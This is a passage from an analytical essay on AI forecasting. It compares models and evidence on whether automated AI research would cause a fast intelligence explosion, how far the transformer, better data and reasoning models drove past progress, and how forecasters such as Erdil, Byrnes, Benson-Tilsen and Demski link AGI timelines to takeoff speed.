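Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, added hardware to this model by assuming an elasticity of 1. The condition for accelerating progress then becomes *λα* > *β*, where *α* is the weight of cognitive labour in research. With their central values of 0.6 for *λ* and 0.5 for *α*, *β* must be below 0.3.

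They then considered AI that could replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. In this model, the extra copies speed up research 2.8-fold and the faster thinking speeds it up 5.5-fold, for a total of about 15. Copies help less because they duplicate each other's work. (They settled on a more cautious median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems will already have found many of the easy improvements.)

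The best evidence on returns comes from past human research. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes a test of whether the quality of algorithms has grown faster than the research effort behind it. Forecasters call the ratio of these growth rates *r*. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of total research effort has more than doubled software quality, and fully automated research should accelerate. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) report central estimates of 1.4 for computer vision (with a range of 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

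Davidson and Houlden started with an estimate of 1.4 for *r*. They raised it to 4 because better training also makes AI more capable and developers can improve a model after its main training. They then lowered it to 1.2 because their scenario has no growth in hardware and because software should become harder to improve over time. Their range for *r* is 0.4 to 3.6, and they give about a 60% chance that progress will accelerate after the initial speed-up. The central estimate is close enough to 1 that changing any of these adjustments could reverse the conclusion.

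From these inputs, Davidson and Houlden calculated about a 60% chance that AI will make more than three years of progress in under a year once it has automated AI research. They put the chance of more than ten years of progress in one year at about 20%.

Takeoff could be fast even if the feedback is too weak to keep progress from slowing. In an example from Eth and Davidson, *r* is 0.7 and software quality first doubles in a month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still improves about 30-fold in ten months.

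The returns may also depend on when AI automates research. Davidson and Houlden assume that *r* falls by about 0.17 each time software improves tenfold, which takes about two years at the recent pace. They therefore lowered *r* from 1.7 to 1.2 for a takeoff in about 2030. If the decline continued, *r* would drop below 1 in about 2032 and reach 0.7 by 2036.

A forecaster who accepts these figures should expect progress to accelerate if AI automates research in 2028, but to slow if that happens in 2036. This inference from date to speed produces the usual pairing of short timelines with fast takeoff. It works only if software keeps improving in the meantime. If AI automates research late because software progress has stalled, researchers will not have used up the easy improvements.

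### Has AI's help reached the threshold?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure whether AI currently contributes enough to research to keep progress accelerating without more people or chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration.

They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score. A 1% improvement in algorithms raises the score by about 0.065 points. If each point makes AI research 15% more productive, that increase raises research effort by about 1%. Algorithms and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so they assume that 1% more effort eventually produces another 1% improvement in algorithms. The threshold is therefore a 15% gain in research productivity per point.

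The score rose by 16 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, to Claude Opus 4.8. In 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that its AI made them four times as productive. Compounded over 16 points, that is a gain of about 9% per point, well below the 15% threshold, which would have made them about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues also think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high.

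Their conclusion depends heavily on uncertain numbers. They used an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also cite an estimate of ten times. In the same formula, the higher estimate lowers the threshold to about 7%, which AI's help would exceed. On the other hand, research effort may be growing faster than they assumed, which would mean a lower return to research and a higher threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

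The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI became much more useful. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably rising, so the latest point may have added more than 9%. In METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), two of them call the calculation "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

AI could cross the threshold well before AGI, which would make AGI arrive sooner, or only after AGI. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a similar threshold with a reproduction number, which works like the multiplication factor in Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor. AI doesn't have to cross this threshold at any particular level of ability. It could do so before anyone notices progress speeding up, and progress can be rapid even if AI hasn't crossed it.

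Human labour could be a bottleneck too, if AI can do only some research tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) distinguishes gains in efficiency, which let the same chips do more of the work AI can already do, from gains in capability, which reduce the share of tasks that only people can do. In its model, research tasks are complements, so cheap AI labour on some tasks can't fully make up for slow human work on others.

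Suppose people must still do half of all research tasks. If each 1% improvement in technology shrinks that share by 0.5%, a 100-fold improvement reduces it from 50% to 5%. If each 1% improvement shrinks the share by 1%, the same 100-fold improvement reduces it to 0.5%. A forecaster who expects the faster decline has reason to expect nearly complete automation sooner and a sharper acceleration on the way there. This belief may affect forecasts of date and speed more evenly than a belief about chips does, because human bottlenecks matter most before AGI. The model leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, so it cannot be used to judge whether those would halt the explosion.

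### Erdil's late date

Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, used bottlenecks to argue against both short timelines and a takeoff driven by software alone. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil 2025) gives a median of about 20 years until AI can do all remote work, a milestone close to AGI. In an earlier discussion, *AI Timelines*, his median for AI that can do 99% of fully remote jobs was 40 years, compared with 13 for Cotra and 4 for Kokotajlo.

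Erdil based his date partly on revenue growth. He estimated that the world pays about $20 trillion a year in wages for work that people could do remotely. The chipmaker NVIDIA's revenue would reach that level in seven or eight years if it kept growing exponentially. He expected growth to slow before then, as it did for internet companies, whose revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but has doubled at most twice since, after inflation.

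He also calculated that in 20 years, $10 trillion a year could buy chips with about ten times the computing power of all human brains together. He thought early AI workers would need at least as much computing power as the people they replace. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but he estimated that AI agents in 2025 were less than ten times faster than people at online research.

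Neither calculation depends on the elasticity of substitution. Erdil cited bottlenecks as a reason to trust the trends. Many forecasts of AGI within a few years assume that AI will first automate AI research and then break those trends. Erdil doubted this because research also needs experiments and data, and because a researcher's job involves much more than writing code. If he is right about bottlenecks, the main mechanisms for early AGI and for a software-only takeoff both fail.

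He also objected to how people measure software progress. Many important algorithms work only at a large scale, so better algorithms may achieve little if computing power stops growing. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which AI's ability equals the training computation *T* multiplied by either *A* or *T*, whichever is smaller. Once *A* exceeds *T*, better algorithms add nothing until developers get more computing power. Past progress has been biased towards large scales, but Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have looked for such algorithms because they expected computing power to keep growing. If growth stopped, researchers might find different ones.

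Erdil conceded that his case against a software-only explosion was "not very strong". He gave about a 10% chance that, at some point in the next decade, algorithmic progress would accelerate tenfold for at least a few months while computing power no more than doubled. He gave about a 30% chance that AI would be able to do all remote work within ten years.

One critic replied that Erdil's forecast ignores AI that is much smarter and faster than any person. A civilisation whose cleverest person was only as able as today's average person, and where everyone's brain ran 50 times more slowly, would surely invent things much more slowly than ours does. The same reasoning suggests that superhuman AI could speed up many fields. This argument supports high returns to intelligence, but it mostly concerns what happens after AI passes human ability, so it is a stronger objection to Erdil's view of takeoff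 than to his timeline.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is at the other end of the range. Erdil cites him as expecting AI to surpass almost everyone at almost everything within two or three years. Whitfill and Wu quote his argument that a temporary lead could become durable because AI will help make smarter AI. He therefore expects both an early date and a feedback effect, but neither statement shows that he inferred one from the other.

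### Returns in the wider economy

Although Erdil's date is late, he thinks AI will eventually automate enough of the economy to produce its own chips, data and power plants, and that this could cause explosive growth. Trammell and Korinek likewise find that automating production alone would greatly raise economic growth, while automating research alone might not.

Erdil expects no large acceleration until AI has automated much of the economy. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) found that much less automation could be enough in their simulations for *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* With AI research on software fully automated and only 5% automation in other sectors, growth became explosive within six years. Bottlenecks did not prevent this as long as AI kept automating further tasks quickly enough. This is much slower than the takeoffs of weeks that Hanson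 and Yudkowsky argued about, but much faster than Erdil's reasoning would suggest.

So far, companies have not clearly earned more from the same hardware as AI has become more capable. Erdil calculated in 2025 that the AI industry earned about $10,000 a year per top-end chip, and that this figure had not grown since ChatGPT's release, despite great improvements in AI. However, Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that chatbots are worth considerably more to their users than companies earn from them. But they also cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms in the past three years.

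Returns to intelligence could be high in AI research and low elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues call the abilities that improve algorithms "narrow" and those that matter to the wider economy "broad". A computer can quickly check whether new code runs faster, so AI can practise that kind of work with little human help. Checking whether someone has managed a company well is much harder. AI research could then accelerate while progress on other work remained slow for lack of suitable data.

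The acceleration could also stall within AI research. Suppose training needs two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that process free, the total cost halves. Progress would be very rapid for a while and then stop until AI or people learned to improve the other process. However, a narrow system might discover a way for AI to learn from much less data, which would turn narrow progress into broad progress.

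If acceleration stays narrow, high returns in AI research link short timelines to fast takeoff less strongly. AGI must do essentially all cognitive work, so its date depends on the abilities that improve last. Someone might correctly predict that AI research will speed up tenfold in 2028 and still be wrong to expect AGI soon afterwards. Takeoff, measured from automated AI research to AGI, would then be slow even though AI had become far better than people at designing algorithms.

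## 2023 to 2026: whether recent AI progress came from few insights or many

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about insights before deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) took over AI research. In 2023 a reviewer on an online forum compared their predictions with what had happened since. The reviewer used only the volume that collects their debate, to avoid cherry-picking either man's best or worst statements from elsewhere. For each prediction on which there was strong evidence by then, the reviewer asked whose followers would have been more surprised by it.

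| Question | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Was a hand-written store of facts such as CYC a promising route to AI? | Yudkowsky was right to say no | Language models do far more without it |
| Will AI arrive before brain emulation? | Slightly favours Yudkowsky, who said yes | AI has advanced much further |
| Can AI projects easily use each other's improvements? | Hanson was right to say yes | Most projects now use similar neural networks |
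| Do algorithms matter far more than computing power? | Hanson was right to doubt it | Progress relied on rapidly growing computing power |
| Does AI need the knowledge people have accumulated? | Unclear | Some Go programs don't, but language models do |
| Does AI need only a few more insights? | Depends on what the question means | See below |

The reviewer thought Hanson had done a little better overall. The question about computing power counted most against Yudkowsky, who had guessed in 2008 that an ordinary desktop computer could run a mind about as capable as a person's. From 2012 to 2020, the computation used in AI training runs doubled about every six months, and better results nearly always depended on this growth. One commenter defended Yudkowsky by pointing out that a laptop can run a good language model once someone has trained it. Another replied that laptop models were much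 weaker than the best ones and, unlike a human-level mind, could not keep learning.

Yudkowsky had said that about ten insights were missing, of which perhaps only one or two were important. Hanson expected a few large insights and a great many small ones. The reviewer thought GPT-4, released in 2023, fitted Hanson's view better, because OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, had said that it improved on GPT-3 in a hundred little ways. A commenter thought the same models supported Yudkowsky, because the transformer rests on a very simple idea and GPT-4 seemed to differ from GPT-3 mainly in size. The commenter thought the hundred little improvements were there because any first attempt is untidy, and expected someone to match GPT-4 with much simpler code within two or three years.

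Both descriptions can be accurate, because "few insights" can mean that the finished system is simple or that people had to discover little to build it. The evidence on whether AI needs accumulated human knowledge is also mixed. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor to AlphaGo, became stronger than earlier versions without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky took this as a sign that such knowledge is easy to replace. Hanson answered that he had always expected narrow tools to manage without it. GPT-4 is much less narrow, and it learned from a large share of everything people have written.

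The belief in key insights combines three claims that need different evidence:

- A few insights account for most past progress.
- Each of those insights produced a sudden jump in ability.
- At least one more is still missing.

A forecaster who expects a sudden takeoff because of key insights must believe that such insights cause jumps in AI capability and that at least one is still missing. Both claims could be false even if past progress came from a few insights.

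### How much the transformer contributed

Older research suggested that algorithms improve gradually. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) describes a 2013 study in which Katja Grace examined chess, Go, physics simulations and two kinds of mathematical problem. She found that improvements were mostly incremental and formed fairly smooth curves over years.

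Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had cut the computation a language model needs to reach a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Their estimate doesn't show whether this gain came from a few discoveries or many. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigated this by training small models with and without particular innovations.

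The researchers first changed one component of a small transformer at a time, such as the method for adjusting the network during training or the way it tracks word order. Most of these changes cut the necessary computation by less than half. Replacing an LSTM with a modern transformer that included all the improvements cut it 7.9-fold, compared with the 21.7-fold reduction expected from multiplying the separate gains. Combining the measured benefits of innovations tested separately can therefore greatly exaggerate progress.

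Next, they trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes to see whether the transformer's advantage grew. The part of the prediction error that training can remove fell in proportion to *C*^(−*a*) for LSTMs and *C*^(−*b*) for transformers, where *C* is the computation used in training and *b* is larger than *a*. A transformer therefore needs computation proportional to *C*^(*a*/*b*) to match an LSTM trained with computation *C*, and its advantage grows in proportion to *C*^(1−*a*/*b*). If *a* were 80% of *b*, for example, a 10,000-fold increase in *C* would make the advantage about six times larger.

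Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to the largest training runs of 2023. Because gains multiply, the shares in the table are on a logarithmic scale.

| Change | Reduction in computation at 2023 scale | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Other innovations together | 2.6-fold | 12% |
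| Total | About 3,360-fold | 100% |

On this estimate, two changes account for 88% of the progress. The smaller was a correction, made in 2022, to advice that a different group of researchers had given in 2020. They had advised developers to put too much of any extra computation into larger models and too little into more data, partly because they had experimented on small models.

The total is 6.5 times smaller than the estimate of 22,000. Even if many small improvements made up the whole difference, the two large changes would account for about 72% of the progress. This is good evidence that a few insights explain most past gains in training efficiency, but Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate from LSTM experiments that used less than 10^17 FLOP to about 10^22. They also note that researchers have spent years learning to train large transformers well, and that similar effort might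 have improved LSTMs. The two changes still account for most of the measured progress if the difference between *a* and *b* is 25% larger or smaller than they estimated.

Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, calls the extrapolation "heroic" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and doesn't consider the case proven, but Cunningham and colleagues consider the bias towards large training runs conclusively established.

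If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the transformer was a key insight, but most of its benefit came gradually. Its advantage over LSTMs was modest in small models and grew as developers used more computing power. The computation used to train notable models increased about fourfold a year, so efficiency relative to LSTMs would have kept rising even without further discoveries. A forecaster who saw only the steady rise might wrongly conclude that researchers kept finding new insights.

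The transformer's benefit arrived gradually, partly because researchers invented it early. If they had invented it in 2023, when far more computing power was available, its 352-fold gain might have arrived within a year or two. Shulman and Sandberg described this kind of hardware overhang. But without transformers to run, companies might not have bought so many chips.

### Better data

Gundlach and colleagues did not test improvements in training data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) chose a publicly known way of building a language model and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They then trained small models using combinations of the two and gave the models ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

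At 10^19 FLOP, six years of improvements in data reduced the computation needed for a given score 12-fold, while better model designs reduced it 3.7-fold. Changing both together reduced it only about 15-fold, rather than the 44-fold that multiplying the two would suggest. The improvement in data came from collecting text from more of the internet and filtering it better. In 2019 researchers used pages linked to on Reddit, while later they trained programs to predict which pages would improve a model.

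The experiment starts in 2019, two years after researchers introduced the transformer, so it can't measure the largest change that Gundlach and colleagues found. This limits how much the result supports Hanson's view that ability comes mostly from content and small refinements. Both studies are consistent with one large discovery in 2017 followed by years of smaller improvements.

Patel and Han also warn against concluding that model design mattered little. They think its main contribution was to let developers use more computing power without training becoming unstable or too slow, a benefit that experiments on small models can't show. Better data may matter less for large models, because they can learn from huge amounts of mediocre text.

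Ho thinks that better data and the advantage of transformers, which grows with scale, both contributed. His best guess is that software improves tenfold a year, which would make DeepSeek-V3, a model from December 2024, about a million times more efficient than GPT-2. He finds it hard to see how the modest differences between their algorithms could explain such a gain. He also points out that AI improved a lot in the year before he wrote, although training computation grew little. Better data would explain that improvement more easily than an old discovery whose value grows with scale would.

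Even when estimates of total progress agree, they do little to show whether that progress came from few insights or many. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates, which all imply that the computation needed for a given ability halves every six to eight months. Two concern training, and the third concerns the cost of running a trained model, which developers can reduce by teaching a small model to imitate a large one.

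### Reasoning models as a possible key insight

The reasoning model has been the best candidate for a new key insight since 2024. This kind of model works through a problem in many written steps before it answers, and developers train it by rewarding successful attempts. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024.

The Epoch Capabilities Index is one way to look for a jump in AI capabilities. The dates and scores below come from data that Epoch AI accessed in September 2026.

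| Period | Highest score at start and end | Points gained | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to June 2024 | 126.2 to 130.0 | 3.8 | 3 |
| June to December 2024 | 130.0 to 142.7 | 12.7 | 26 |
| December 2024 to June 2026 | 142.7 to 162.5 | 19.8 | 13 |

Progress seems to have jumped in the middle period, when reasoning models arrived. It then slowed but remained much faster than in the first period. The contrast is somewhat exaggerated because the first period starts with GPT-4, which was unusually far ahead of its rivals.

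Epoch AI instead fitted one straight line to the record scores of reasoning models and another to those of earlier types. Reasoning models improved by 14 points a year and the others by 6. On the day OpenAI released o1-preview, the line for reasoning models was already about 4.7 points higher, a real but limited jump equal to about nine months of progress at the earlier rate. The score of o1-mini, 136.6, was still within the range expected for a new model under the older trend, but the full version of o1, which OpenAI released three months later, was clearly above it.

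Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight kinds of curve on four measures of AI ability. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models best predicted later results on the capabilities index, METR's time horizons and a set of mathematics tests. The fourth measure, which gives models five attempts to write working code without outside tools, showed no acceleration. Several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted results well on the first three, so the data don't establish that there was a single break.

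The timing is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the index's acceleration to April 2024, five months before o1-preview. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* places the start of faster progress on METR's measure in February or March 2024 and notes that several models without built-in reasoning were already on the faster trend.

Part of this conflict could come from the method. If an analyst draws two lines that must meet, a sudden jump moves the meeting point earlier. Epoch AI's two lines cross in early February 2024 when extended backwards, even though one of them contains no model from before September. An early break is therefore compatible with a jump in September.

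Non-reasoning models provide a better reason for doubt. Their record score hardly changed between March 2023 and February 2024, but then rose by 11 points in a year, from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5, which is close to the later rate for reasoning models. Something other than reasoning may therefore have sped up progress, although some of these models may have benefited from reasoning research. DeepSeek-V3, for example, was trained partly on the output of an early reasoning model.

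Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* instead measures the gain as an equivalent increase in training computation. Based on how OpenAI's earlier models improved with more computation, it estimates that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much to match o1 on a test of difficult science questions. Estimates for other models and tests ranged from no gain to 100-fold, with a central value of about 10-fold.

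Part of that gain comes from spending more computation on each answer. One model from Anthropic produced 10 to 20 times as much text when it reasoned at length, and longer reasoning seemed to contribute about as much as the new training. Roughly a tenth of the tests compared showed essentially no improvement. The largest gains were in subjects such as mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers.

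Reasoning training also depended on earlier progress. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that it began to work partly because better data had made language models good enough to solve some problems before the training started. The training rewards success, so a model that never succeeds can't learn from it. If Millidge is right, the new method was the last of several necessary steps. Yudkowsky thought a modest insight could seem responsible for all the progress when it came last in this way.

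Faster progress, whatever its cause, implies both an earlier arrival of AGI and a shorter takeoff. Suppose AGI is 30 points above the best current model and takeoff covers the last 10 of them, though nobody knows what score AGI would get. At 6 points a year, AGI would arrive in five years and takeoff would last 20 months. At 14 points a year, AGI would arrive in just over two years and takeoff would last about nine months. A discovery that speeds up later progress can therefore support both short timelines and fast takeoff, even if it produces only a small immediate jump and AGI requires no further insights.

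### What a smooth index can hide

A smooth rise in the index doesn't mean that AI's abilities improved smoothly. *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where a rise from 85 to 100 and a rise from 115 to 130 may not be equal gains in intelligence. The size of a point depends on the assumptions of the statistical model. A gain of three points could therefore be a minor improvement or the difference between an assistant that needs constant correction and one that can work alone.

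Combining tests can also hide a leap in one area. In a simpler index that averages 20 tests, a discovery that raises two scores from 10% to 90% and leaves the rest unchanged would raise the average by only 8 percentage points. An ability that no test measures doesn't affect the index.

Frequent releases can divide one discovery into several steps. OpenAI's early reasoning models raised the record from 130 to 136.6 in September 2024 and to 142.7 in December. A Google model then led briefly before another OpenAI reasoning model reached 147.1 in April 2025. Competition makes the steps even smaller. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median leader held it for about seven weeks.

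A jump in the index doesn't prove that anyone had a key insight, either. GPT-4 scored about 13 points higher than the version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI released three months after GPT-4. That gap is twice the rise from the previous record to o1-mini. If GPT-4 was better mainly because it was larger, as the commenter on the 2023 review believed, one of the largest jumps came mainly from scaling.

The index does rule out the strong claim that a single discovery suddenly produced most of the improvement on the tested abilities in this period. The record score rose by 36 points between GPT-4 and June 2026, and no single release added more than 6.6 points (18%). After December 2024, the largest increase was 3.2 points.

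These data provide much less evidence about whether another insight is missing. Steady gains are evidence that existing methods still work, but AI could keep improving on tested tasks for years while still lacking something that AGI needs. Several forecasters believe that AI does lack something of this kind.

Researchers may also have difficulty recognising a missing insight. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an innovation whose advantage grows with scale can look unimpressive in a small experiment, and might even make a small model worse. Someone may already have published the missing idea and abandoned it after a small test. Recognising its value would then depend partly on who can afford to try it at full size, and the first successful test would use hardware large enough to show most of its benefit immediately.

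## 2025 and 2026: forecasters who hold one forecast without the other

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks that AI lacks a core idea. Once researchers begin to make that idea work, he expects AI built on it to go from seemingly irrelevant to vastly superhuman within about two years. But in *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he guesses that AGI will take 5 to 25 years, and he allows that it could take longer. Belief in a key insight is therefore not enough to make someone forecast both a fast takeoff and AGI very soon.

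Forecasters who expect short timelines without a fast takeoff, or the reverse, are a useful test of the four premises. If someone accepts a premise but holds only one of the two forecasts, the other must depend on something else.

### One missing idea and a very fast takeoff

Byrnes bases his belief in a missing idea on the human brain. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, contains about 100 million repeating units, and he thinks they run more or less the same learning algorithm. The instructions for building a brain must also fit in the human genome, which is rather small. Like Yudkowsky, he cites the small evolutionary distance between chimpanzees and people. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of conflicting theories of how the cortex works, but nobody has turned one into a program that can do what the cortex does.

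He also assumes, without arguing for it in the essay, that language models will never reach AGI, however much developers improve them. His example of what AGI could do is found a company and grow it to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help, which is arguably harder than a professional's cognitive work.

The missing idea could be simple and still be decades away, although if it is simple and valuable, someone should perhaps have found it already. Byrnes concedes that valuable technologies rarely appear suddenly when people could have invented them years earlier, but he gives a few exceptions, such as Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. He also points to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Nobody has proved it despite a million-dollar prize, but the proof may still turn out to be elegant.

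Byrnes thinks a human-level AI of the new kind would take about 1,000 times less computation to train than GPT-4, or roughly 2e22 FLOP. Davidson's median estimate, which assumes the algorithms of 2020, is about 50 trillion times higher. The two estimates don't conflict, because Byrnes is describing an algorithm that nobody has found. A low training requirement can't bring AGI forward until someone finds that algorithm, so Byrnes accepts a low requirement without forecasting a very early date.

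He measures takeoff from when the new method still seems irrelevant to AGI to when it produces superintelligence. He guesses that crossing that gap will take no more than about 30 person-years of research, which a team of 15 could do in two years. He says that crossing the same gap takes millions of person-years in AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025.

The length of takeoff depends heavily on when it starts. If it began with GPT-4 in 2023, it would last roughly 7 to 27 years in the future Byrnes expects, because language models would be useful long before the new method worked.

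Byrnes thinks most of the work comes before anyone notices the new method. Language models became useful quickly because they imitate human writing. A brain-like AI would have to work out nearly everything for itself, as AlphaZero did when it learned by playing against itself. AlphaZero took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled player and very little more to pass everyone. Few people will pay attention to the new method until it does something that language models can't, and Byrnes thinks it will then be close to superintelligence.

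He challenges people who expect a gradual takeoff to name an obstacle that would let the new AI do impressive things but keep it from reaching superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of research. He can't think of one. If researchers got stuck on a detail, they could look for the answer in the roughly 100,000 papers neuroscientists have written about the brain.

In terms of Bostrom's equation, Byrnes expects a fast takeoff because he thinks improvement will be easy once someone has the right idea. Forecasters who expect language models to become superintelligent quickly usually think AI will greatly increase the effort that goes into improving it. Byrnes doesn't rely on AI improving itself. He argues that the important part of takeoff will be over by the time AI is excellent at AI research, so evidence about returns to AI research would change his forecast very little.

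### Would weaker versions come first?

A commenter who expects a slower takeoff replied that researchers will build worse versions of the new method first. Developers could run these versions on the huge computers they already own, and combine them with language models or train them to imitate people. The commenter expected someone to automate large parts of AI research this way more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming computer. A guide of about 30 pages could explain how modern language models work, but those models still took years to develop.

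The commenter also questioned the lesson from AlphaZero. In Go, each tenfold increase in computation seemed to raise the program's skill by two to four standard deviations on the human scale. At that rate, going from a skilled player to far beyond the best one would take 30 to 300 times more computation. The commenter expected smaller gains when AI matches top human experts, about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase. The same climb of about 5.5 standard deviations would then take nearly 40,000 times more.

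That number is less of a problem for Byrnes than it seems. If the first human-level system needs only 2e22 FLOP, 40,000 times more is about 40 times the computation that trained GPT-4, which data centres built for language models could probably supply. Byrnes's argument therefore depends on the first working version being efficient. If it is wasteful, developers will use up their spare computing power just to reach human level, and further progress will have to wait for better algorithms or more chips.

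The commenter's objection about early versions seems stronger. Companies have strong reason to try a promising method on their largest computers, even if it wastes most of the capacity. This would bring useful AI sooner and make takeoff more gradual, contrary to the usual pairing of short timelines with fast takeoff. In another reply, a participant estimated that takeoff would last six months to a few years, with some chance of about a decade, and said this estimate did not depend much on whether language models could reach superintelligence.

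In 2023 a believer in slow takeoff proposed to Byrnes that they use AI revenue as a test. Someone who expects a fast takeoff might think that yearly AI revenue just before the explosion could be anywhere between $10 million and $10 trillion, with an equal chance for each of the six tenfold steps. General AI systems seemed likely to earn about $1 billion in 2023, which ruled out the lowest two steps. Believers in slow takeoff had always expected revenue to pass that level, so the evidence favoured their view by 3 to 2. At $100 billion it would favour their view by 3 to 1.

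Byrnes answered that his view implied no prediction about this revenue, because he did not consider language models an early form of AGI. He said they might become as important as the internet and then stop improving. The other person replied that if such systems transformed the world first, takeoff would be slow whatever Byrnes called them. Byrnes's answer is consistent, but it means he can't use Shlegeris's inference. He has no reason to expect AGI late because today's AI is weak, or early because it is commercially successful.

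### Benson-Tilsen and Demski on missing ideas

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen asked Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, why he was confident that AGI would come soon. Benson-Tilsen understood Demski's probability to be about 50% by 2029 and later quoted it as 60% by 2030, and Demski did not dispute either figure. Benson-Tilsen described the milestone as an AI that improves itself quickly and without limit, so Demski's forecast already included a fast takeoff. His early date therefore can't show whether he would still expect a fast takeoff with early AGI if he estimated the two separately.

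Benson-Tilsen thinks that general intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas, and that there is no strong evidence researchers already have most of them. Evolution tested whole organisms over their entire lives, so it could improve ways of thinking whose benefits take years to appear. AI developers, by contrast, mostly train models on short tasks with easily scored answers.

He doesn't claim to know how many ideas are missing, and he argues that people should therefore spread their probability over many decades. He gave less than a 4% chance that the work AI companies were doing would lead to AGI by 2030. He has elsewhere put his median at about 2075, with little confidence in the number.

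The two men agreed that language models of the time did much worse on new problems than on familiar ones, and that they needed far more data than people do. Benson-Tilsen took these as signs that the models lacked something important. Children work out for themselves what a chair is and then learn the word, while language models mostly copy the concept from people. He thought that when a model did something that seemed to require general intelligence, observers concluded only that the model was more general than they had believed, when they should also have concluded that the task required less generality.

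Demski answered that AI companies keep finding ways around such limits. A model that only imitates human text is limited to roughly what people can write. After developers began to reward answers that people preferred, the limit became what people can recognise as good. Reasoning models raised the limit again, because a computer can check answers that no person could have produced. Demski doubted that further progress needed deep, once-a-century insights. He also thought AI didn't have to overcome all its weaknesses before an intelligence explosion, as long as it kept improving at the skills that speed up AI research.

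They also disagreed about a competition in which researchers train language models on about as much text as a person encounters. Some of these models reached the level of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2. Demski took this as evidence that language models don't fundamentally need huge amounts of data, and that a larger effort might reach GPT-4's level. Benson-Tilsen replied that the models were still much worse than the best ones. The result weakens the claim that language models can't learn at all from little data, but it doesn't show that they can learn new ideas as people do.

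Benson-Tilsen accepted that AI would help companies do more of what they were already doing, but he doubted that it would more than double the pace of the work that leads to AGI, because most researchers never have the kind of idea he thinks is missing, and ten times as much spare time would not produce ten times as many. His late date for AGI therefore depends on believing both that key ideas are missing and that AI will not greatly speed up the search for them. If he thought AI could find the ideas itself, he could believe that just as many were missing and still expect AGI much sooner.

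Demski also thought the chance of superintelligence arriving in any given year would fall sharply after 2030, because companies can't keep multiplying their spending on computing power. If it hadn't arrived by then, he expected progress to slow, and he would count its absence as evidence that current methods are inadequate. Benson-Tilsen asked why so much of the probability should lie in the next few years, when AI might need anything from a small adjustment to a great deal of new work. Demski replied, in part, that the important factor is how quickly developers are adding resources, and they were adding them exceptionally fast.

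Demski also described how other people influence his forecasts. He expects superintelligence to take decades when he has been talking to Benson-Tilsen, and less than ten years when he has been talking to Kokotajlo. He had recently moved towards the shorter view because of OpenAI's first reasoning model and the arguments in AI 2027. His account supports the idea that some people adopt timelines from the people they talk to, though one account can't show how common this is. If Demski had also adopted each friend's view of takeoff, his two forecasts would have moved together without either being a reason for the other.

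### Whether a new paradigm has to be late

Benson-Tilsen and Byrnes both expect AGI later than Demski because they think current methods lack something. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that this belief is a poor reason to dismiss an early date. He is responding to critics such as the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. According to Alexander, LeCun thinks the first AGI may use deep learning but not language models, while Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else.

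Alexander uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that a wait will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far. Researchers invented the transformer nine years before he wrote, so he expects the next idea of that size in about nine years. He dates modern deep learning to 2010, so the next advance as big as deep learning should take about 16 years. In a common version of the rule, if *T* years have passed since the last advance, the chance that the next one arrives within *t* years is *t*/(*T* + *t*).

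| Years from 2026 | Chance of an advance as large as the transformer | Chance of an advance as large as deep learning |
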